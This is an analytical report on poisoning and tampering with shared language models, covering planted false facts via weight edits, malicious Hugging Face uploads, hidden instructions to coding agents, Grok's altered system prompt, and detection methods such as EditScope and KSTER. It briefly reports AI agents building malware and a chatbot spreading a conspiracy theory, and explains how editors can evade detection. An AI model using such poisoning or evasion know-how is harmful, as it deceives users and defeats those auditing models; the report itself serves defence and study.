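Stricter thresholds don't solve the problem. A hub that rejected every upload whose score differed from the original's by more than 0.05 percentage points would have rejected PoisonGPT, but also nearly every legitimate adaptation, since ordinary training easily moves a score by a point or more. A two-point threshold would let through most legitimate models, but also PoisonGPT. Huynh and Hardouin make the same argument about false alarms and misses, and add that the community would have to keep inventing new tests.

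They also considered whether open training data and code would let a sceptic check the published weights by repeating the training and comparing the results. But small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights each time, and training a large model again just to check it usually costs too much.

### What attackers have uploaded since

Confirmed attacks through hubs have mostly delivered malicious code. The best-documented recent case used the same kind of deception as PoisonGPT. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation of it on Hugging Face, posted by an account called Open-OSS.

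HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's creator copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The one important change was an instruction to run a file that came with the model. On Windows computers, this file fetched a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

The page reached first place in Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, partly because 657 of the accounts that liked the page had names that followed two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is therefore unknown. The episode weakens the idea that careful users can rely on popularity. Huynh and Hardouin had speculated in 2023 that a well-funded attacker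 might push a poisoned model to the top of a ranking by making it perform well. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter seem to have reached the top of the trending list by using fake accounts.

More cases followed in the autumn. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reported a wave of counterfeit models, including imitations of Qwen2, that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. One of the most popular fakes contained no language model. In late November the security company JFrog found a supposed version of Meta's Llama that was really a program for stealing credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built and uploaded the program, and had infected its own machine while testing it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 pages involved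 the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) describes the widest search so far, which covered the 3,273,389 public model pages on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. Two of the five had a Windows trojan attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. Their publisher had also changed the chat template, the text that this software wraps around every prompt, so that each answer began with a command that would unpack the trojan. The user still had to run that command. The other three carried hidden instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

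Four details of this case matter for planted facts.

- The publisher first uploaded the models with the trojan inactive and changed the template only on 26 November, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recounts. A model that passed inspection when someone first downloaded it could therefore be harmful after an update.
- The accounts did not pose as Alibaba or any other large developer. They offered "uncensored" versions under names of their own, and the most popular of these had 1,488 downloads. People evidently do install altered models from publishers they know nothing about.
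- A chat template affects every conversation, much like a chatbot's standing instructions. An attacker could put a false statement there instead of a command. Anyone who opened the template could read it, which is not true of an edit to the weights.
- Düzgün's free checking tool inspects the file and its template without running the model. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), it can also produce a cleaned copy that keeps the original weights. A ROME edit would survive this cleaning, because it sits in the weights.

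Hubs also have weaknesses that checking the publisher's name would not reveal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in a popular program for loading models that let a specially prepared page run code despite a safeguard meant to prevent it. Hugging Face fixed them in May 2026, before the details came out in July. Also in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An intruder with enough access could in principle replace a model under its genuine name.

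### No confirmed case of planted facts

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone outside research publishing a model with planted false facts. The closest recent example is also a demonstration, and it involved code. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer in cybersecurity, trained an open model to write programs that an attacker could take over. Ten poisoned examples were enough, and the experiment took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

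Attackers have a good reason to prefer malware to false facts. A thief can turn stolen passwords into money almost at once, while a false fact benefits the attacker only if the right person asks about it, believes the answer and acts on it. Planting one would make more sense for someone with a particular interest, such as a company that wants its product recommended or a government that wants an event misremembered. Such an attacker would need to mislead only a few well-chosen users and would have a strong reason to keep the edit secret.

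The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant false facts in a shared model. Researchers can recognise malware by a file's contents and the servers it connects to, and they scan millions of uploads for it. Nobody seems to be scanning hubs for false facts on a similar scale. Someone who found one would probably take it for an ordinary mistake unless they compared the copy with the original. Malicious code is still the better-documented danger for someone downloading a model today.

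### Do enough people use downloadable models?

The objection that too few people use open models for PoisonGPT to matter much was strong in 2023 but is much weaker now, at least for businesses. It rests on the fact that most people use AI through services such as ChatGPT, whose weights outsiders cannot edit and upload again. Huynh's own remark about GPT-J's limited abilities also supports it.

The most detailed evidence is a report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees. According to the chairmen, as summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), American companies large and small are adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen examined the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere,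 which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen for customer support. One handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run each one. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

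Figures for the wider market are rougher. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by the amount of text processed, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter passes requests on to many different models, so its customers are mostly developers who compare models. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, but they also leave out companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, and the chairmen warn that data of this kind could greatly understate the use of Chinese models. The chairmen also found that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository, but download counts are easy to inflate, as the fake Privacy Filter showed.

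Millions of people may therefore get answers from a downloadable model without knowing it, but none of this is evidence of tampering. The chairmen are worried about the original developers in China and dependence on them, whereas PoisonGPT was about a stranger altering somebody else's model. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) cited an earlier finding that Chinese models covertly censor and manipulate information to comply with Chinese law. If that finding is right, the falsehoods are in the official release, and a matching hash would only confirm that the customer had received an unaltered copy of it.

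The specific evidence about security is also thin. The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Their fifth finding is that the models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren calls this part "handwavy" and points out that it applies to any AI system. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and finds little or no evidence for the usual security arguments for restricting Chinese models.

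Large companies may also be harder to fool than the users Huynh and Hardouin had in mind. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files against their hashes, accepts only secure file formats and treats its models' output as untrusted. Such hash checks would have stopped PoisonGPT. A small clinic or school that picks a medical or history model from a hub probably takes fewer precautions, and the chairmen did not study such users.

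The report by the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) is most relevant to planted facts for what it shows about tracing models. The committees warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere legitimately did much the same when it built Composer 2, Cursor's main model, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny quotes the committees' chairmen as saying that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. If someone had planted a falsehood in that base model, Cursor's users would not have known where to look for its source.

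The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, The Straits Times reports in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb's customers would then learn that they were talking to a version of Qwen, but not who had changed it since Alibaba released it, or how.

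## Changes made from inside: Grok, ByteDance and the Hugging Face conversion service

PoisonGPT could mislead only people who downloaded the wrong copy of a model. A change to the original reaches everyone who uses it, whether the change comes from an employee or from an automated service whose edits model owners routinely accept. Youssef and colleagues expect malicious edits to do the most damage when they are made at the companies that develop language models, because so many other people build on those models.

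### Grok's standing instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an Elon Musk company that is now part of SpaceX. Users of the social network X can ask Grok a question in a post, and it replies publicly. The software adds the same instructions, known as a system prompt, before every question.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a user asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then moved on to the supposed genocide and an anti-apartheid chant, according to SpaceDaily. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary also got an explanation of the theory.

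xAI explained the episode late the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. An xAI employee made the change, as Newsday (2025) reported. The company already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but the employee had got around it. xAI did not disclose what happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

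The statement does not quote the instruction. The only account of its content came from Grok. Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* that Grok told users its creators had instructed it to accept the theory. Chatbots can invent such explanations, so this is weaker evidence than the company's admission. But it fits Sutradhar and Roger's finding that a model that goes along with a claim in its prompt usually mentions the claim's source.

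The new text became part of the input for every question, but Grok's weights stayed the same. The change reached every user as soon as it went live. It was as easy to reverse as to make, because deleting the text restored the old behaviour from the next reply on. Replies that Grok had already posted stayed online until someone removed them.

People noticed the change because the replies were so odd. In knowledge-editing terms, it had very poor locality, since it altered answers about television and baseball. Grok also posted these answers publicly, where anyone could compare them. In a private chatbot, each user would have seen one strange reply and might have ignored it. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would probably have lasted longer too.

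The incident is mixed evidence about planted facts. One person changed what a chatbot told a very large audience, which is the aim of this kind of attack. But the Scherzer reply did not state the falsehood as fact. Grok called the claim "highly debated" and reported what some people argue, which still gives a conspiracy theory far more credit than it deserves.

404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok did this for a few hours. Platformer adds that someone then deleted many of the replies, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Users and journalists reported the problem publicly. xAI said when the change was made but not when its own staff noticed it.

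Although the change was made in plain English, outsiders also could not tell which answers it had affected without seeing the text. The Decoder (2025) reported that days later, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

### Why review did not stop it

A similar incident had occurred three months earlier, in February 2025, when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed the company's culture. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should", because the company deliberately let users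 see the prompt.

The open prompt helped users find the line, but only after the line had gone live. The employee's right to change the prompt was the weak point in both February and May.

After the May incident, xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also promised round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers and began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only the first measure would have prevented the change, and only if the software that runs Grok blocks any prompt a second person has not approved. A written rule would not have been enough, since xAI already had one. Monitoring and publication can reveal a change only once it is live, although they could have shortened the few hours this one lasted.

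Published prompts can also differ from the ones a chatbot is using, so people may end up checking the wrong text. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update that had brought back an older set of instructions. The software developer Willison checked the published history of the prompts and found that it didn't contain one of the sentences xAI blamed. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand at the time, and Willison suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

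### The intern at ByteDance

An employee with access to training can do damage that nobody would see by reading the model's prompts. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model. The company did not disclose this publicly until 19 October, after rumours about the case had spread on Chinese social media.

Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern worked on the team that develops the company's advertising technology. According to a fact check by the news service Yicai Global, the intern interfered with one of that team's training tasks, and so did not have to break in from outside. Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* adds that ByteDance described the work as a research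 project. The company informed industry associations and the intern's university.

ByteDance disputed most of the rest. Social media posts had claimed that the sabotage disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. The company called these claims seriously exaggerated but gave no figure of its own. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts the damage at $10 million in its headline, a figure that also comes from the posts. ByteDance also said that its commercial projects, online business and large language models were unaffected, and that the intern had no experience at its AI Lab.

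ByteDance has an interest in playing down the damage, and no outsider has confirmed its account. The anonymous posts are no better as evidence, so the extent of the harm remains unknown. ByteDance did not say how long the interference went on or who discovered it. Companies can keep such cases private. ByteDance announced this one two months after the dismissal, and might not have done so without the rumours.

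Nothing in the company's account suggests that the intern planted a false fact. Only disruption of training has been confirmed, and that is easier to notice in one respect, because engineers whose training runs keep failing have a reason to look for the cause. A few hundred false documents slipped into the training text would not have given them that reason.

ByteDance has not described the intern's method in any detail, so it is unclear which control would have stopped the sabotage. If the intern altered code or settings that colleagues' training runs relied on, permissions that let each person change only their own runs would have helped. A log of who changed what would have shortened the search for the culprit. Neither measure stops people from sabotaging work assigned to them.

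### A trusted bot on Hugging Face

In the third case, the trusted insider was a piece of software. Many models on Hugging Face come in an older file format that can contain program code as well as weights, and the code runs as soon as someone loads the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, which holds only the weights, and set up a service to convert old files. When a user enters the name of a model page, the service loads the old file and converts it. An official account called SFconvertbot then sends the result to the page's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

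Anyone could ask the conversion service to convert any public model, including other people's. To convert a file, the service had to load it, which meant running whatever code the file contained. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could exploit this with a specially prepared model.

HiddenLayer's researchers carried out only part of the attack on the real service. Their model ran its own code there and contacted a server outside Hugging Face, and the service still produced a pull request. The researchers did not take the password-like token that lets SFconvertbot make proposals, but the same code could have accessed it. An attacker could therefore have sent the token out and then proposed changes to any model page in the bot's name.

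The researchers tested the last step, a lasting takeover, only on an imitation of the service they had built. A change they made there stayed active after they reloaded the page. On the real service, such a change could have let an attacker alter every model that other people submitted later. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) describes the hijack as hypothetically possible.

The bot could only propose changes, but owners readily accepted them because they came from Hugging Face and promised better security. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Microsoft and Google had accepted some. HiddenLayer checked each company's ten most downloaded models and found that those that had accepted a change from the bot had more than 16 million downloads in total in the previous month. An attacker who controlled the bot could have put an edited model on the genuine page,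 without needing a misspelled name.

No evidence has emerged that anyone compromised Hugging Face's conversion service. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model it singled out, but it asked whether somebody had compromised the service before and advised owners to check their models. It contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. Neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News describes a fix.

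Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors software, had reported this weakness nearly a year earlier, listing the conversion program as open to attacks that run arbitrary code. The program also showed a safety warning to people who ran it manually on their own computers. Between that audit and the second report by outside researchers, the public service continued to load strangers' files alongside the bot's token.

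Separating file conversion from the bot's token would have been the most effective control. HiddenLayer argues that untrusted code should never run inside such an important application, even in an isolated environment. The service could have converted each file on a temporary machine without any token, then had a second program, which never loads the old file, submit the result. An attacker could still have tampered with the conversion of a single model, but could not have taken over the bot.

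The service did have one automatic check, which stopped the conversion if the new file's size differed from the old one's by more than 1%. HiddenLayer got past this check, but it would not have caught a planted fact anyway. As Youssef and colleagues point out, methods like ROME add no weights to a model, so the edited file is the same size as the original.

### A line of text and a block of numbers

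One of the Google pages is for an image recognition model with 3.8 million downloads in a month. Its owners rejected a proposal to edit the README, the plain-text description of the model, but accepted the bot's proposal to add a new file of weights. They may have had good reasons for both decisions, but they could judge only the README edit by reading it.

In July 2025, xAI addressed another fault in Grok. When users asked for its opinion, Grok sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject and adopted that view. Willison (2025) found the correction in the published prompts. It included a line telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis". The line is in plain English, so readers can see its purpose and debate whether it will work.

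The edit behind PoisonGPT, by contrast, can't be understood by reading it. In GPT-J, the matrix that ROME changes has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so it contains about 67 million numbers, and the edit changes almost all of them slightly. Someone who compared the old and new versions would see millions of small differences and nothing about Yuri Gagarin. HiddenLayer makes the same point about pull requests, saying that owners need a program to compare two versions of a model because people can't read the files.

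Such a program is conclusive when the right result is known in advance. Converting a model to a new format should not change any weights, so an owner could have loaded both files in a secure environment and rejected the bot's proposal if any weight differed. Like a hash comparison, this test cannot verify updates that are meant to change the weights.

An unreadable change is also harder to undo. If the xAI employee had edited Grok's weights so that it gave one false answer about South Africa, restoring the old prompt would not have fixed it. If the edit had gone live together with a month of useful training, going back to the last clean copy would also have discarded that training.

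## Finding and undoing planted edits: classifiers, EditScope and KSTER

Operators who suspect that someone has planted a false fact want to identify it and restore the old answer. How much they can find out depends mostly on what they have access to. Some can only question the model and record its output or internal states. Others have the edited weights, as does anyone who downloads a model from a hub. Operators who also kept the previous version can learn far more by comparing the two sets of weights.

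### Testing a list of suspect facts

ROME and similar methods tend to make a model assign an unusually high probability to the new answer. In experiments by Holmov and colleagues, GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5%, but after ROME edits it gave the planted answers 87%. A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into groups, can use these high probabilities to recognise edited facts.

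*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used four methods to make 1,000 edits each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers then asked reworded questions about edited and unedited facts, recording for each question the model's internal state and its 1,000 highest probabilities for the next piece of text. They trained a classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts using AdaBoost, a standard technique that combines many simple rules. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is high only if most of the facts it flags are edits and it flags most of the edits. On an unedited model the score was just under 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

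| Editing method | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91 to 98 |
| MEMIT | 74 to 89 |
| MALMEN | 62 to 76 |
| MEND | 54 to 81 |

MEND and MALMEN use a second network, trained beforehand, to compute the weight changes. MEND made the models more confident about unedited facts, which helps hide the edited ones.

The classifier did about as well when the researchers trained it on edits to the original GPT-J and tested it on a version trained further to follow instructions. This is encouraging because hubs are full of such adapted copies. Classifiers had more difficulty with a different collection of facts. For MALMEN, those trained on one collection scored only 26% and 7% on another. The researchers also assumed that the checker knows which editing method the attacker used.

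In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the kind of edit as well. Their classifiers sort facts into six groups: ordinary updates, misinformation, offensive statements, stereotypes, misleading advice about behaviour, and unedited facts. They tested eight classifiers on four models and three editing methods, not including ROME or MEMIT. The best combination put 13.8% of the facts in the wrong group, and a typical one about 25%.

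Some of this success may come from differences in the text rather than from signs of editing. The ordinary updates came from a different set of questions than the harmful edits, and some of the harmful answers were blatant, such as one that recommended suicide. In several settings, a classifier given only the text of the question and answer did about as well as those also given the model's probabilities. A subtle false claim about a drug dose would look much more like an ordinary update.

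Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on one editing method and tested them on another. In 111 of 144 comparisons, a classifier kept more than 60% of its score. They consider this promising, but a classifier that scored 0.8 on the first method could fall almost to 0.48 on the second and still be counted among the 111.

### False alarms and honest edits

The classifiers of Li and colleagues did worst on unedited facts, which they tended to mistake for edited ones. This is a serious weakness because nearly all facts in a real model are unedited.

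If an operator checked 10,000 facts, 10 of them malicious edits, with a classifier that missed 13.8% of malicious edits and flagged 13.8% of harmless facts, it would catch about 9 of the malicious edits. It would also flag about 1,380 of the 9,990 harmless facts, so only about one flagged fact in 160 would be malicious. This is only an illustration, because the 13.8% is an error rate over six groups, not a false-alarm rate.

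The classifier would still save work. If a reviewer needs five minutes per fact, checking the flagged facts would take about 116 hours, compared with 833 hours for the full list. But nobody should delete a fact or block a contributor because of a flag alone. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%.

Even a perfect edit detector would flag honest edits along with malicious ones. If honest contributors had edited 500 of the 10,000 facts, it would flag 510, and somebody would have to look up each one to find the 10 malicious edits. It would also miss any false statement the model had learned in its original training.

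### Reading the planted answer from the weights

People who download a model usually have no list of suspect facts, because the edit could concern anything. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditScope, a method that doesn't need one. ROME changes a single matrix, and EditScope takes this matrix as input and trains other weights in the model to output the planted answer from it. Instead of a question, the model always gets the same five meaningless tokens (the units in which it processes text).

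The researchers trained EditScope on 600 edited matrices with known planted answers and tested it on 300 others. For ROME edits, it output the planted answer in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. For r-ROME, a variant that avoids the collapses described earlier, the lowest figure was 88.5%. Accuracy was at least 85% for relations absent from the training set.

Applied to PoisonGPT, EditScope would at best output the planted answer, "Yuri Gagarin", and the checker would still have to work out which question leads to it. Youssef and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess the relation in the planted fact. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3, compared with 3.6% for random guessing.

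EditScope also depends on the original model, because the researchers made its training matrices by editing that model. Anyone who can do that could simply compare the suspect matrix with the original. EditScope might be more useful for copies that someone has trained further, where a comparison shows changes everywhere, but the experiments used freshly edited models. Every test matrix also contained an edit. EditScope would presumably output an answer even for a clean matrix, so the checker needs another way to tell whether a matrix has been edited.

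### Removing the largest components

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to reverse edits without knowing what they are. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix M as a sum of simple terms:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^{\top} + \dots$$

Each term responds to one input direction, v, and produces one output direction, u. The singular value σ measures the strength of the response, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. A ROME update is also a single term of this form. It is usually a strong one because it has to override the old answer, so it tends to be among the first few terms of the edited matrix. The method deletes those terms.

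For example, suppose the original matrix is the identity and an edit adds 9 in the top left corner. The singular values are now 10, 1 and 1, and deleting the largest term gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Reversal removes the edit, but it also removes the 1 that was originally in the corner. So the method is better at removing planted answers than at restoring the original ones. A real matrix has thousands of terms, so losing a few does little harm. On six general tests, Llama 3 scored about the same after reversal as before it.

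The table shows results for single ROME edits. For each model, it lists the number of terms that restored the most answers. All other figures are percentages.

| Model | EditScope finds planted answer | Terms deleted | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
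| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

The method works best when a single term captures the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest term pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20 because the edit was spread over several terms.

A checker who doesn't know the original answers can't choose the best number of terms as the researchers did, so results in practice would probably be somewhat worse. The restored answer can also differ from the original. Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets" before one edit, but with "for the New York Jets" after the edit was reversed. Tebow, an American athlete, belonged to both teams at different times. In Qwen2.5, the procedure failed to undo an edit that made the model name Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series.

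Edits made with newer methods are harder to find and undo. For MEMIT, the best reversal rates were 55% in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit makes the planted answer stand out much less, and EditScope found it in less than 3% of cases. Restoring even 64% of the original answers in Llama 3 required deleting 2,162 terms from each edited matrix, more than half of the total.

The same procedure can help show whether a matrix contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 terms, had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages each time, and counted how many different continuations each passage got. The average was 1.37 for the original GPT-J and 2.46 for edited versions. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, with 1.36 for the original and 1.84 for edited versions. These averages don't show how often the test would flag an unedited model as edited.

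The biggest drawback for a shared model is that reversal removes honest edits along with malicious ones. After Youssef and colleagues edited 1,000 facts at once with MEMIT, reversal restored the old answers for 47% to 67% of them, depending on the model. If those edits had been corrections from hospitals, about half of the corrected errors would have returned.

### Other ways to recover the old answer

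Holmov and colleagues reverse edits by setting some of the edited weights to zero, using a mask, the single set of weight positions mentioned earlier. They trained it on 3,000 edits to make the original answer more probable than the planted one again, while removing few weights and keeping the model's other output close to the original model's. The masks remove 4.5% to 15% of the weights in a matrix. On edits not used in training, the top answer with the mask applied matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

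The mask partly repaired the damage ROME had done to GPT-2 XL, reducing perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7. But in LLaMA-3.2 edited with MEMIT, it raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

The mask can also hinder new edits. When Holmov and colleagues left it in place while editing with ROME, edit success fell from 98% to 38%. This might help an operator who carries out edit requests itself, but it would hinder honest edits just as much. The mask would not protect a downloadable model, because anyone with the weights can run it without the mask.

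A method from September 2026 changes how the question is split into tokens, without changing the model's weights. Software normally splits a given text the same way every time, but other splits are possible. For example, "radium" could become "rad" and "ium" or "ra" and "dium". A targeted edit relies on the key that the subject's name produces with the usual split. An unusual split produces a slightly different key, which can be enough for the model to give its old answer.

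Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, tried this on five models with 8 to 13 billion weights and six methods of editing or deleting facts. The old answer came back for 38.6% of the unusual splits. Their procedure, Toketive, runs the same question through the model with many different splits. It uses those that make the model's internal state noticeably but not completely different from the usual one. If too few answers agree with the usual answer, Toketive flags the fact as edited. It then treats the most frequent of the disagreeing answers as candidates for the original.

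Toketive detected modified facts with an F1 score of 84.2% in tests that included edits made with AlphaEdit. The original answer was among its five most frequent candidates in 74.5% of cases. It requires no training and no earlier copy of the model, but whoever runs it must know which question to ask. Baser and colleagues present Toketive as an attack because it can also recover personal information that a developer has deleted.

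They tested only facts that the models answered correctly with the usual split. An unedited model with low confidence in its answer about a rare drug might also change that answer when the split changes, which would set off a false alarm. Baser and colleagues also found that fine-tuning suppresses the old answer more effectively than targeted editing does, although it causes about five times as much change in related facts. Toketive might therefore miss falsehoods planted by training on documents, and experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that these are the most durable.

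### Comparing the weights before and after

An operator or hub that keeps the earlier version can subtract the old weights from the new ones and get the update itself. The KSTER method of Sun and colleagues can then identify the subjects of the edits. It works because the editing formulas leave the subjects' keys in the update in a slightly distorted form, and multiplying by C, the summary of existing keys, removes the distortion. For ROME, this multiplication cancels the C⁻¹ in the numerator:

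$$\Delta W_{\text{ROME}}\,C = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

Every row of the result is a multiple of the edited subject's key.

As an example, let the key be (1,0) and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the update are then multiples of (1,−1), which points 45 degrees away from the key. Multiplying (1,−1) by C gives (1,0), the key itself.

MEMIT's formula contains (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, which does not cancel so easily, but a standard identity in matrix algebra turns the update into

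$$\Delta W_{\text{MEMIT}} = R\,(I + K^{\top} C^{-1} K)^{-1} K^{\top} C^{-1}$$

Multiplying by C removes the last factor:

$$\Delta W_{\text{MEMIT}}\,C = \big[R\,(I + K^{\top} C^{-1} K)^{-1}\big]\,K^{\top}$$

The rows of Kᵀ are the keys of the edited subjects. Multiplying Kᵀ by the matrix in square brackets makes each row of the product a weighted sum of these keys, so the row space of ΔW·C lies in their span. This holds whatever new answers the editor chose, because those answers affect only R.

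KSTER next scores each candidate subject by the share of its key's length that lies within this span. In the example, a candidate with the key (1,0) scores 1, and one with the key (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6. The number of independent rows in a MEMIT update normally equals the number of edits, so the checker also learns how many subjects to look for.

The success rate of over 99% mentioned earlier is for Llama 3 8B and facts from CounterFact. Across three models, two collections of facts and batches of 10 to 100 edits, KSTER identified between 93% and 100% of the subjects on average. It worked equally well on edits made with AlphaEdit, where EditScope had failed. Comparing only the two versions' output probabilities was much less effective. With 100 edits to Llama 3, this found 68% of the subjects edited with MEMIT and 45% of those edited with AlphaEdit.

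A second step is to find the question that each edit was meant to answer. KSTER tries a list of candidate questions and picks those for which the new model's answer has much higher confidence than the old model's. For the CounterFact edits made with MEMIT, the right question ranked first in roughly a third to more than half of cases, and in the top 20 in at least 94%. The checker can then ask both models the question to see the old and new answers.

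Sun and colleagues suggest that auditors could use their method to check whether an update contains only the corrections its author has announced. If a hospital declares new dosages for ten drugs and the check finds an eleventh subject, the host can ask for an explanation before publishing the update. In a system like CollabEdit, this check would reduce the privacy that clients joined for. It would also not show whether the ten declared dosages are correct.

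The checker has to know the editing method and have the true subject on the list of candidates. The checker also needs a good estimate of C, but 100 text samples were enough for MEMIT. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can blur the fingerprint by mixing in the keys of unrelated subjects. A planted edit combined with ordinary training would probably be harder to find too, because the training changes the weights in many other directions.

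A host that has both versions can easily undo an edit by restoring the old matrix. If it also logged each update separately, it can subtract the bad one and keep later edits, although those edits may have depended on the model's state when they were made.

### Large models and hidden triggers

Almost all of these experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, and most of the methods need fresh training for each model and each editing technique. Research on trigger-activated backdoors gives some idea of what to expect from larger models. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years looking for ways to detect such backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that analysing weights works best on small models when there are reference models to compare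 them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner for downloaded models on five models with backdoors and 17 clean ones. It classified four of the five as backdoored and labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Such a scanner can help an investigator decide where to look first, but a hub could not use it to approve uploads.

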